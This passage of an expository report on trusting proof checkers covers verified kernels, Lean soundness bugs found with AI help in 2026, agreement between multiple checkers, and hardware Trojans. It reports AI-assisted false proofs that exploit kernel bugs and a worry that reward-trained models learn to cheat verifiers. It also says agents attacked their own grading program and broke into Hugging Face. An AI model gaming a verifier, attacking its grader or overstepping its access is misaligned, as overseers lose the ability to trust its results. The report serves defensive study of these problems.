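Davis and Myreen then proved the kernel itself sound in a different proof assistant, HOL4, and combined this with Myreen's verification of the Lisp system that runs Milawa. Their final theorem, published in 2015, is that any statement Milawa reports as proved when running on that system is true.

Candle is a version of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell verified down to its machine code in 2022. It uses CakeML, the verified compiler whose machine code HOL4 computed by inference. Candle looks much like HOL Light to its users and reads the same dialect of OCaml. They proved that every statement the running machine code reports as a theorem is true in higher-order logic, given whatever definitions and axioms the user has added.

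"Reports" here means that Candle's kernel sends the theorem through a separate channel that other code can't write to. The channel is needed because users can write programs that print anything, including a line that looks like a theorem. The guarantee covers only that channel, so it doesn't apply to what someone reads in an ordinary terminal window.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The processor behaves like the formal model of it.
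- The operating system loads the right bytes and leaves the program's memory alone.
- The short piece of C code that handles input and output works as the model describes.
- Any axioms that the user adds are consistent with the rest.
- A collection of sets exists that is large enough to give higher-order logic its meaning.

HOL4, which checked the proof, must also be sound. The OCaml compiler doesn't have to be trusted, and the text-changing trick that threatened HOL Light is not a concern.

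Candle also offers a way to resolve the dispute about large kernels. In 2023 Abrahamsson and Myreen added a fast calculator to its kernel, which made some proofs by calculation run several orders of magnitude faster, and they extended the soundness proof to cover the new code. The kernel got longer, but a reader who accepts the soundness proof has to read only the statement of what it proves. If AI systems make such proofs easy to produce, the number of lines in the kernel will matter less than whether a proof covers all of them.

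Rocq and Lean have larger kernels and richer logics, which makes them harder to verify. MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, formally describes Rocq's logic in Rocq itself. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues used it to write a separate checker and prove that it accepts exactly the expressions that satisfy the described rules, leaving out modules and a few other features. The checker relies on every calculation in the logic eventually ending, which they had to assume because nobody can prove it within Rocq. The proof does not cover Rocq's official kernel, where developers have found roughly one critical bug a year by the team's count.

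Lean4lean had made less progress when Carneiro described it in December 2024. He wrote the checker in Lean because Lean can be used to prove things about Lean programs. It could already check all of Mathlib, 20 to 50 per cent more slowly than the official kernel. He had formally defined the typing rules and proved basic facts about them, such as that a well-typed expression stays well typed when a variable in it is replaced with an expression of the same type. He hadn't yet proved that the checker's code follows the rules.

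One obstacle was a mistake in Carneiro's own earlier work. His 2019 thesis, the main reference on Lean's logic, gave a proof that an expression has only one type, if types that compute to the same thing count as one. The proof sorted typing arguments into levels and assumed that putting an argument of level j into one of level i gives an argument whose level is the larger of i and j, but the result can be as high as i + j. The Lean4Lean paper downgrades the theorem to a conjecture. Carneiro still believes it, and a correctness proof for the checker would need it in some form. There is a route to proving Lean's consistency without the conjecture, but the 2019 consistency proof no longer applies directly because of nested types and other additions in Lean 4.

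The error lasted about five years in a human proof about the logic that people use to check proofs. The formal soundness proofs of con-leche and con-ron come with some loss of coverage, since each checker gave no verdict on six of the Arena's 150 valid files.

### What Gödel's theorem rules out

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of a certain strength can prove its own consistency. The theorem covers any system that can express basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check, so it applies to the logics of Metamath's main library, HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq and Lean. If S is such a system and Con(S) is the statement that no proof in S ends in 0 = 1, then

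if S is consistent, S does not prove Con(S).

A proof that S leads only to true statements would also show that S never leads to 0 = 1. So if S is consistent, nobody can give such a proof within S. The proof needs an assumption that S can't justify.

In 2006, Harrison used HOL Light to prove that its own logic is consistent when the axiom that an infinite set exists is left out. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add a stronger axiom about the existence of large sets. The proof for Candle was done in HOL4, which has essentially the same logic as HOL Light, so Candle's theorem needs a similar assumption, that a large enough collection of sets exists.

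Proving Lean consistent takes a stronger assumption. Carneiro's thesis proved that Lean is consistent if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, remains consistent with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals added. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that no construction from smaller sets can reach it, and ZFC can't prove that one exists. The types in Lean's endless hierarchy, each of which contains the one before, play a similar role. According to the thesis abstract that Broekhoff reproduces, the assumption can't be weakened, because for each number n, Lean can build a model of set theory with n inaccessible cardinals.

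Gödel's theorem limits only proofs that a system's rules lead to true statements. A proof that the checker follows the rules doesn't imply that the rules are consistent, so the theorem doesn't prevent a system from proving this about its own checker. Davis could therefore use Milawa's kernel to justify its successors. A system's proof of its own consistency would be worthless anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

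The assumption borrowed from set theory is probably the least worrying item in the trusted computing base. Mathematicians have used set theory for over a century without finding a contradiction in ZFC, and an AI system can't introduce one. It could conceivably find one that people have missed and use it to prove any statement, and every correct checker for the logic would accept the proof.

### Who checks the checker?

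A soundness proof needs a proof assistant to check it, and that assistant needs its own soundness proof, and so on. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) use this regress to criticize OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, 162 of which came with proofs checked in Lean. They write that to accept those 162, a mathematician must trust the language model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the engineers who wrote the kernel. They object to the claim on Lean's home page that a minimal kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", and cite Thompson's lecture to show that no such guarantee exists.

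They are right about the kernel and the compiler but wrong to include the model's reasoning, because a sound kernel rejects a bad proof however the model arrived at it. The translation matters only for the statement and its definitions. They also attribute nanoda's acceptance of the false Collatz proof to "shared architectural blind spots". But according to the Lean Language Reference, Kumar got past nanoda with an unrelated bug. The other false proof that nanoda accepted does look like the result of a shared blind spot.

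Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, made a more general version of the argument in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016). Whether a verifier is a person, a program or a whole community, one can ask who verified it. He concludes that verification can make errors less likely but never rule them out. This is true of all human knowledge, so it isn't a special objection to checking proofs by machine.

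In practice, the regress can end once it reaches something people can read. Each level can be much smaller than the one before. A proof of 17 million lines rests on a checker of a few thousand, and a soundness proof for that checker can reduce what people must trust to a theorem statement, some definitions and the kernel that checked the soundness proof. If that kernel has 500 lines, a person can read it in a day, and hundreds of people can do so independently, write their own versions and compare the results. Their conclusion about the kernel is then a well-supported judgment rather than a proof.

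In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton repeat this in 2026 and conclude that a proof nobody can read isn't really a proof. But people can put a short kernel through that process once and then use it to check any number of proofs that nobody will read. By their own standard, a 500-line kernel that many mathematicians have studied would deserve belief. Their objection that an unreadable proof gives no understanding still stands, but someone who only needs to know whether a claim is true can do without understanding.

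The reply is much more convincing for some checkers than for others. The Lean kernels in everyday use have thousands of lines, and people read them for years without finding the bugs of July 2026. Levien's 350 lines of Python are easy to read, but the Python interpreter that runs them is hundreds of thousands of lines of C. To end the regress in something readable, someone would have to write a verifier for a logic as simple as Metamath's, in a language that the chain from hex0 can compile early on. The prover would then have to supply its proofs in that logic, however long they are.

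## What happened when strong AI systems were used against proof checkers?

In 2026, several people began using AI systems to search Lean's kernel and other checkers for soundness bugs. The usual goal of such a search is a proof of False, which would let a prover get any statement accepted.

### The first searches

In March Tristan Stérin, a computer scientist, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search several kernels. Claude found seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, but none in Lean's official kernel. Stérin cautioned that the counts can't be used to rank the kernels, because experts had helped more with some systems than with others. The counts also reflect only what one model could find at the time. Between 22 July and 21 August, when stronger models were available, Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness bugs in the official kernel and the code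 closest to it. AI systems helped find at least five.

In April a programmer tested lean-zip, a data-compression program that ten AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the test, which targeted the program rather than Lean's kernel. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation, because a Claude agent that knew the code was verified might give up early, and then set the agent to look for bugs. Over about 19 hours, its tools ran the program almost 106 million times on random and altered inputs. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but the unverified part that reads archive files crashed on a malformed file. The agent also found a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

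Testing with Csmith had shown the same pattern in CompCert, where the errors were in the parts without proofs. The April overflow didn't lead to a false proof. But Lean's official kernel uses the same runtime, and another bug in that runtime did lead to one in August.

Patrick Hulin found the first of the eight summer bugs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel failed to check one kind of declaration for undefined variables. To exploit this, a prover needed code running in the same process as the kernel, and according to the Lean Language Reference, such code already has cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The next bug was more serious because a false proof that exploited it still worked when exported as plain data.

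### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar, who had helped build CakeML and Candle, published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described what happened next in a postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's post on the discussion site Tildes, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day. The flaw was in the code for nested types, not in the logic itself. A missing check let part of a declaration through without inspection.

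Nanoda did inspect that part of the declaration, but a week-old copy of it accepted Kumar's proof too. An unrelated bug kept that copy from checking the name of a type in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof passed both checkers because the expression that Lean's kernel skipped was one that the old nanoda accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for such types is a port of the official code.

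Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the two bugs became known within days of each other, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that models had just become strong enough to find the kernel bug. If the model did use the report, this would be an ordinary security problem, because an attacker can learn from a public bug report how to get past every copy that people haven't updated. Lean Language Reference therefore advised anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update both programs. On 20 August the kernel bug was also added to the public register that security teams use to track vulnerabilities, under the title *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (VulnCheck, 2026).

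### August and September

The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), dated 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel, including the two July fixes. The developers classed five of the twelve as soundness bugs and a sixth as a possible one. Two of the five, including the Collatz bug, also affected people who used comparator. According to the notes, running nanoda as well would have protected them, though Kumar had shown that this depends on having a current copy.

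Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more soundness bugs, which the company's internal models had found. The patch release Lean 4.33.1 (2026) fixed them on 21 August:

- The kernel's faulty cache made its answers depend on the order of comparisons. An OpenAI agent produced two different false proofs from this bug, and nanoda rejected both.
- The kernel sometimes misjudged whether an expression was a proposition. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof as well. The developers believe that lean4lean would not.
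- A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory. Turning this into a false proof took a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were safe.

According to the notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026), all three bugs need deliberately constructed input. They therefore endanger people who check proofs from strangers but pose little risk to mathematicians who check their own.

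In the August patch, the developers also stopped using old versions of GMP, the library that does Lean's arithmetic on large numbers. Versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean give wrong results in rare cases, and the portable Linux copies of Lean had included version 6.1.2. A reader could have checked every line of Lean's kernel without finding these bugs, because they are in GMP.

In September the security company Trail of Bits published a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits in a few lines. The proof relies on a bug in Lean. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the company explains that its staff found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to test a new way of reviewing code. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text, and for some extreme inputs its logical definition and its compiled version gave different answers. A proof that used both answers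 could derive a contradiction. The bug also involved a memory problem. Someone on the Lean team proposed a fix for that about 90 minutes after the report, and the developers adopted it within about three hours. Correcting the mismatch took five days.

The kernel was not at fault. The proof used an option that lets compiled code settle a question. When a proof uses this option, Lean adds an axiom to the list it prints for the theorem, so anyone who looked at the list would have seen that the proof depended on the compiler. The Riemann proof uses only the three standard axioms, so it could not have exploited this bug.

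### What agreement between checkers is worth

People run several checkers because small probabilities multiply. If two checkers each accept one mistaken proof in a million, and their errors are independent, the chance that both accept a given mistaken proof is one in a trillion.

Engineers have used the same reasoning for machines that must not fail. Several programmers write the same program separately, and the machine runs all the versions at once and compares their answers. The Airbus A310, for example, controlled its slats and flaps with two separately written programs and disconnected the system if the programs disagreed by too much.

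John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

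Six of the 27 programs never failed. In all, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, and the other four on more than 99 per cent. Yet on some inputs eight programs failed together. Even if every program had failed on 1 per cent of the tests, which is worse than any of them did, an input on which eight or more failed would have turned up only about once in 5,000 repetitions of the whole experiment if the failures were independent. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, quotes the experiment's conclusion that independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level" for this problem.

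Knight and Leveson had suspected this before they started, because people find the same parts of a problem difficult even when they work alone. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were very similar.

Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. A second experiment gave a milder result. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults in twenty versions of another program, fewer than 12 per cent of them correlated. Most of the correlated faults were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them. Only two were difficult, and both came from an ambiguous specification. An ambiguous specification could cause correlated faults in the Lean checkers too.

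In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argue that experiments can't justify the assumption that very reliable programs fail independently. Showing that two checkers fail together less than once in a trillion proofs would require testing them on roughly a trillion proofs.

For honest mistakes, the possibility that two checkers share a flaw hardly matters. Suppose that when one checker accepts a mistaken proof, the other also accepts it one time in a hundred, because their authors overlooked the same thing. The chance of both failing rises ten-thousandfold, from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸, which is still only one in a hundred million.

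When a prover searches for flaws, the relevant number is the chance, p, that a checker contains at least one flaw the prover can find. If p is the same for every checker, the checkers are independent, and the prover can always combine their flaws in one proof, the chance of getting a false proof past all n checkers is p^n.

| Number of checkers | 10% chance of a findable flaw in each | 50% | 90% |
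|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 25% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3% | 59% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1% | 35% |

The percentages in the top row are invented, but in the summer of 2026 the true figure for Lean's official kernel was effectively 100 per cent for anyone with a strong enough model. The chances still multiply across checkers, but it takes many checkers to stop a prover that can usually find a flaw in each one.

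The table is too optimistic where checkers share a flaw. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten checkers have the same findable flaw, perhaps because their authors relied on the same mistaken description. With a 50 per cent chance of a separate flaw in each, the total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 5.1 per cent,

and an eleventh checker would make almost no difference. The second of Selsam's bugs, which was in both the official kernel and nanoda, looks like a flaw of this kind.

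The table is also too pessimistic, because flaws don't always combine. If one false proof passes only Lean's kernel and another passes only nanoda, putting both in one file doesn't help, because each checker rejects the proof that the other accepts. A single argument has to get past both. That was possible in the Collatz case because Lean's kernel skipped part of the file, so Kumar could put something there that fooled nanoda. OpenAI's agent had no such freedom in the two false proofs it made from the order bug, and nanoda caught both.

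De Moura's postmortem concludes from the Collatz case that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs. This is a good argument when errors are accidental, because two distinct bugs would almost never coincide in one proof by chance. It is weaker against a prover that searches for such combinations, since one of the two bugs was already public and a single person with an AI model was able to combine them.

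The Riemann proof is a better example of what agreement between checkers can achieve. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that by the evening of 20 November, nanoda and con-leche had accepted the full export and lean4lean had accepted every compiled module. Sutherland built the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which contains all eight of the summer's fixes. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published a day later, added con-ron and several checkers written by other people in different programming languages to the list. Dozens of people had also built the library and produced the same export file.

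A false proof would have needed to exploit a flaw in every one of these programs, which the soundness proofs of con-leche and con-ron make especially hard. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a system related to the prover helped run the checkers. This would matter more if Claude itself were under suspicion, and someone who suspected it would start the checkers by hand.

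### Do attacks make the checkers stronger?

De Moura argues that a set of kernels under constant attack grows stronger, because each attack exposes a bug that the developers then fix, protecting everyone who updates. With several kernels, an attacker also has to defeat all of them at once. In an interview with the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*), he said that mathematicians are right to ask whether Lean has bugs. He added that community members had used checkers they built themselves to check OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, a September 2026 result with hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean.

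The record since July gives him some support. The developers fixed most of the reported bugs within hours or days. They also changed the kernel so that it rechecks the reasoning rules it generates for new types and no longer calculates with numbers above a certain size. These changes should stop some bugs that nobody has found yet. Breitner wrote a tool called lean-inductive-models, which caught both false proofs that used the order bug.

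But a quick repair shows only how soon the developers acted after someone reported the flaw. The September text bug was in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Anyone who had found one of these flaws earlier and kept quiet could have used it until the developers fixed it.

Suppose a checker has six flaws left, and attackers and defenders are equally good at finding them. The defenders then have a 50 per cent chance of finding each flaw first, so their chance of finding all six first is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. Even with a 90 per cent chance for each flaw, their chance for all six is only 53 per cent. The defenders can also recheck old proofs after each fix and expose a false one, but that helps only if nobody has done anything irreversible in the meantime.

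De Moura's argument is therefore most convincing when the defenders have models about as strong as the attacker's and more time to use them. The best case is what happened when OpenAI tested Lean with its internal models and reported what the models found. If a prover is far more capable than any system that has tested the checker, the checker's survival of earlier attacks is weaker evidence that it can be trusted. Similarly, Claude's failure to find a bug in Lean in March was weak evidence about whether one would be found in July.

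Two specialists who know Lean's weaknesses disagree about how bad this will get. One has about eight years' experience in formal methods and also works in computer security. The other writes and reviews code that extends Lean for the Mathlib Initiative. In September 2026 they publicly bet 256 dollars, with the loser paying a charity of the winner's choice. The bet is on whether, within a year, someone will publish an AI-made Lean proof that passes comparator, gets the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers and takes at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

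The security specialist bets that this will happen. AI companies train models by rewarding them for correct answers, and Lean suits this because a program can decide whether a proof is valid. If a bug lets a false proof through, the model gets the same reward as for a real one. Models trained this way have often learned to cheat, and he sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. He wonders whether OpenAI's models came across some of the summer's bugs by cheating during training. But the developers say the three bugs that Selsam reported came from adversarial testing, which suggests a deliberate search. The specialist also has little faith in human readers, since code can be made extremely hard to interpret.

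His worry doesn't depend on Lean alone, because AI agents acted on outside software without permission in 2026. The most prominent case was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) notes that the agents first attacked the program grading them.

The Mathlib programmer also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he bets against the claim because he thinks experts would expose a false proof within two days. Lean users can write tools that examine a proof from many angles, and a trick that gets past the kernel is likely to look odd from at least one of them. For example, if someone writes out the faulty declaration from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the declaration reaches the kernel. A program could do this for every declaration in a suspect proof and list the ones that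 fail. Investigators can also study the exported file without running the prover's code. Hiding a trick in source code requires unusual commands, which a text search can often find.

He worries most about the size of proofs. A small exploit would be easy to find in a short proof, but AI systems can write a hundred million lines, and somebody would have to decide where to look. He also admits he has given little thought to errors in the trusted statement, where his inspection tools would help least.

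I think the programmer has the better side of the bet for a famous result over a single year. Experts would all examine a surprising proof, and a disproof of the Collatz conjecture would invite suspicion at once. Gopinathan's report came three days after Kumar's publication, but reviewers who examined the proof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat. A false proof would attract much less suspicion if its conclusion were something everyone already believes, or one of the thousands of routine theorems about software that nobody discusses.

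The bet can't measure the worst outcome, in which a false proof fools everyone for the whole year, because the security specialist wins only if somebody exposes the proof. Two days may also be longer than people are willing to wait, since the declaration of full confidence in the Riemann proof came after only one.

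## Can the hardware that runs the checker be trusted?

The soundness proof for Candle and DeepMind's proofs about Signal both rely on a formal model of the processor, which states what each instruction does to registers and memory. The model follows the manufacturer's manual, but no proof can ensure that a physical chip does too. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) therefore lists hardware, along with compilers and operating systems, among the things a proof assistant's reliability depends on. A chip can depart from its manual because of a design mistake, a faulty part, or deliberate alteration.

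### Mistakes and faults

The best-known design mistake came to light in 1994, when the mathematician Thomas Nicely was adding up reciprocals of prime numbers and noticed that Intel's new Pentium sometimes divided wrongly. Intel had left five entries out of a table that the chip used for division. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that one random division in nine billion would go wrong, but that estimate doesn't apply if an adversary picks the numbers. A second Pentium with the flaw would have given the same wrong answer, while Intel's older 486 gave the right one.

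Physical faults are less regular. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and a badly made or worn processor core can occasionally miscalculate. Google engineers reported in 2021 that they found a few such cores in every several thousand machines. Most faults during a proof check would crash the program or make it reject a valid proof. To get a false proof accepted, the fault would have to occur just as the checker was processing the bad step. If that happened in one run in a million, runs on three machines would all go wrong about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, because random faults on different machines are independent.

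### Deliberate changes

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture. Most companies that design chips send a file describing the shape of every transistor and wire to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues write in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) that a single foundry employee with access to the file, or someone who intercepts it on the way, could make a small change. A software update can't remove the change once the chip is made.

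Two published demonstrations show why such changes are hard to find. The first adds no parts to the chip. Foundries make transistors by adding traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon, and the choice of dopant determines how each region conducts. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) proposes changing the dopants in a few existing transistors, which can leave them stuck on or off. The wiring stays as designed, so comparing the chip with a known good one under a microscope reveals nothing. The researchers tried this on Intel's design for a random-number generator, according to Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*. A random-number generator is a good target because numbers that have become easier to predict can still look random.

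A dopant Trojan can use only the circuits that are already there, which leaves little room for a trigger that keeps it dormant, so ordinary testing is more likely to set it off. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem with a single added gate. Triggers usually count events with hundreds of gates, but A2 uses a capacitor, which stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches between 0 and 1, a little charge flows into the capacitor, and the charge leaks away while the wire is quiet. If the wire switches fast enough for long enough, the voltage crosses a threshold and the circuit forces one bit in the processor to a chosen value. The team chose the bit that separates ordinary programs from the operating system.

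Yang and colleagues put the circuit into empty space on the layout of an open-source processor and had the chip made. A program written to trigger the circuit did so, but a varied set of benchmark programs did not.

Whoever supplies a proof influences what the processor does while checking it, so a long proof could in principle trigger such a circuit. The extra privileges that A2 grants wouldn't help a prover much, because only running code can use them and an exported proof is plain data. A Trojan aimed at a proof checker would instead have to change the result of the right comparison among trillions of instructions.

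### What a microscope finds

The usual way to look for Trojans is to photograph a chip and compare it with its design file. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) describes how Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues tested this method on chips from four manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres). Thorben Moos, one of the team, had designed the chips for his doctorate. He couldn't alter finished chips, so he altered the design files instead, and his colleagues searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

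They exposed the lowest layers of each chip and took several thousand images with an electron microscope. Those layers hold the standard cells, ready-made blocks that each carry out a small logical operation. Software then compared every cell with the design. It found 37 of the 40 changes, including all of those at 90, 65 and 40 nanometres; the three it missed were at 28 nanometres. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, few enough for people to check one by one.

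Preparing a chip for the microscope destroys it, so an inspected chip can't be used to run the checker. If someone altered the masks, the stencils from which a foundry prints its chips, every chip printed from them carries the Trojan and inspecting one is enough. If only one chip in 100 is bad, an inspector must destroy 299 random chips for a 95 per cent chance that a bad one is among them. If an attacker swaps one buyer's chip after delivery, inspecting others from the batch won't reveal the swap.

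In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images with a better method. It reduces each cell to the positions of its vias, the vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and checks whether another type of cell would fit those dots better than the one in the design. Their comparison covers the 24 changes in which one standard cell replaced another.

| Generation | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
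|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The many false alarms at 65 nanometres came from bright specks that the software misidentified as vias. Catching all 24 of these swaps is still a weak guarantee, because Moos hadn't sought out the replacements that would be hardest to detect.

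To find out what a careful attacker could do, Dorschel and colleagues compared pairs of cell types. They averaged up to 50 copies of each type to remove noise, then scored each pair by the share of vias that coincide. Two versions of an OR gate, for example, match in 12 of 16 vias and score 0.75. At 28 nanometres, five pairs of cells with different functions scored 1, as did one such pair at 90 nanometres and one at 40. The closest pair at 65 nanometres scored 0.97.

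Nearly all the lookalikes are pairs of gates with opposite outputs. One such pair is XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and XNOR, which outputs 1 when they agree. Processors use gates like these to test whether two numbers are equal, which a proof checker does constantly.

Dorschel and colleagues then altered the layout of a small open-source processor called Ibex so that its privilege check always passed. This took three swaps in the 65-nanometre version and two in the 28-nanometre one, with no rewiring. They didn't have the altered chips made. The change has no trigger, so any test of a forbidden operation would expose it. They expect a version with a trigger to need many more swaps.

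As a defence, designers can tell their software not to use any of the nine cell types involved in the five perfect matches at 28 nanometres. An attacker can still insert those cells, but they no longer resemble anything in the design. In a test on the Ibex layout, excluding them increased the area by only 0.013 per cent and the power by 0.022 per cent.

The method doesn't help if the design file was already bad when it left the design company, which the study assumes didn't happen. Dopant changes also remain a problem, because although special electron-microscope techniques can make dopants visible, Dorschel and colleagues expect that covering a whole chip this way would be costly and difficult. They also predict that lookalikes will become more common as cells shrink, and the fastest processors of 2026 are several generations past 28 nanometres.

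### Verified designs and chips made for inspection

Comparing a chip with its design is useful only if the design is right. Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, proved this for a simple processor called Silver. They described its circuit in Verilog, a standard language for hardware, and used HOL4 to prove that the circuit carries out its instruction set. For every number of instructions k there is a number of clock cycles m such that

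state of the circuit after m cycles = state the manual prescribes after k instructions.

CakeML's compiler theorem ends at the instruction set, where the Silver processor's theorem begins, so the two combine into a single theorem that connects a program's specification to the processor's Verilog. Silver has run programs including the CakeML compiler and a proof checker for OpenTheory, a format that several HOL-style proof assistants share. It runs without an operating system, which removes another large component from the trusted computing base.

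The theorem still assumes that the memory outside the processor works and holds the right program at the start. In the team's word-counting example, it also allows only about 5 megabytes of input, far less than the Riemann proof's 17 million lines would need. To run Silver, the team used an FPGA, a chip whose owner can turn it into almost any circuit by loading a file. Commercial software from Xilinx, the FPGA's maker, translated the Verilog into that file, and neither the software nor the FPGA has been proved correct.

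An FPGA has one advantage over an ordinary processor, which is that nobody at the foundry knows which part of it will later compare numbers in a proof checker. A Trojan would have to locate its target inside a circuit that the owner loads afterwards and can rearrange. Precursor, a pocket computer built by the hardware engineer Andrew Huang, uses this approach. Its main processor is an open-source design on an FPGA, which owners can rebuild from source, and its keyboard and screen are simple enough to inspect.

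Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, also describes a way to inspect finished chips without damaging them. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, which ordinary camera sensors can still faintly detect. Huang removed the infrared filter from a cheap camera, shone an infrared lamp on the bare back of a chip and photographed the circuits through the silicon, with the chip still soldered to its board. Owners can therefore inspect the same chip they will use, as long as its package leaves the back exposed.

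The images resolve details of about a micron, enough to count and measure memory blocks. They can't resolve a single logic gate, which is only about 0.8 microns tall on a 28-nanometre chip, so Huang proposes combining the camera with a self-test that mixes the chip's normal working state into a checksum. A Trojan that faked the answers would need its own copy of that state, and he estimates that a few bits of it would take up several square microns, enough to change the image. But a dopant Trojan adds no area, and A2's single gate would probably escape both methods because it is very small and does nothing if the test rarely switches its wire.

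### A chip from AI agents

In August 2026 Jason Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, reported in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* that he had gone from application code to a finished chip design in five weeks by directing a small group of Claude agents. He is unusually open about which tool checked which step.

Lean's kernel checked only the first link in the hardware chain, from the specification to the design files that Lean generated. Hickey checked two other links with Yosys, an open-source chip-design program, and a SAT solver, which searches for an input on which two circuits behave differently. One link runs from the design files to the Verilog that the chip tools read, and the other from that Verilog to the netlist, the list of gates and the connections between them. The remaining link is a miter, a test circuit that feeds the same inputs to two designs and outputs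 1 if their results differ. A bug in any of these tools could hide a mismatch. According to Hickey, a proof kernel couldn't have done the two Yosys checks, because no public tool could translate arbitrary Verilog into Lean.

The kernel-checked part of the chip is also small. In the version submitted on 10 August, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, which store one bit each, came from kernel-checked Lean files, and the other 614 came from Verilog that agents wrote. Of the revised design's 11,212 logic cells, 12.9 per cent came from Lean's generated files and 61.9 per cent from agent-written Verilog, which includes the processor core. The older Silver project got further on this point, because its theorem covers a whole processor.

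Hickey says that "no hallucinated proof can pass" Lean's kernel. That is fair for practical purposes if the agents make only honest mistakes, but Lean's developers fixed three more soundness bugs a week after he took his final counts. The chip doesn't exist yet, and its maker expects to deliver it in May 2027. The design files are public and the layout has only 43,884 cells, about 3 per cent of the number the Bochum team examined, so someone could compare the finished chip with its design.

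### Why a proof checker is an easy case

Much of the research on hardware Trojans concerns chips that protect secrets or control access. An encryption chip can leak its key while producing only correct output, so comparing its output with a good chip's would not reveal the leak. A proof checker has no key to leak, needs no random numbers or network connection, and should give the same verdict on the same file every time. A Trojan can therefore do harm only by changing the verdict, and anyone with a copy of the proof can repeat the check.

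A prover who wants a false proof accepted must get the same wrong answer from every machine that people use to check it. One machine that checks the proof correctly will expose the fraud, provided that somebody uses it and people wait for the result.

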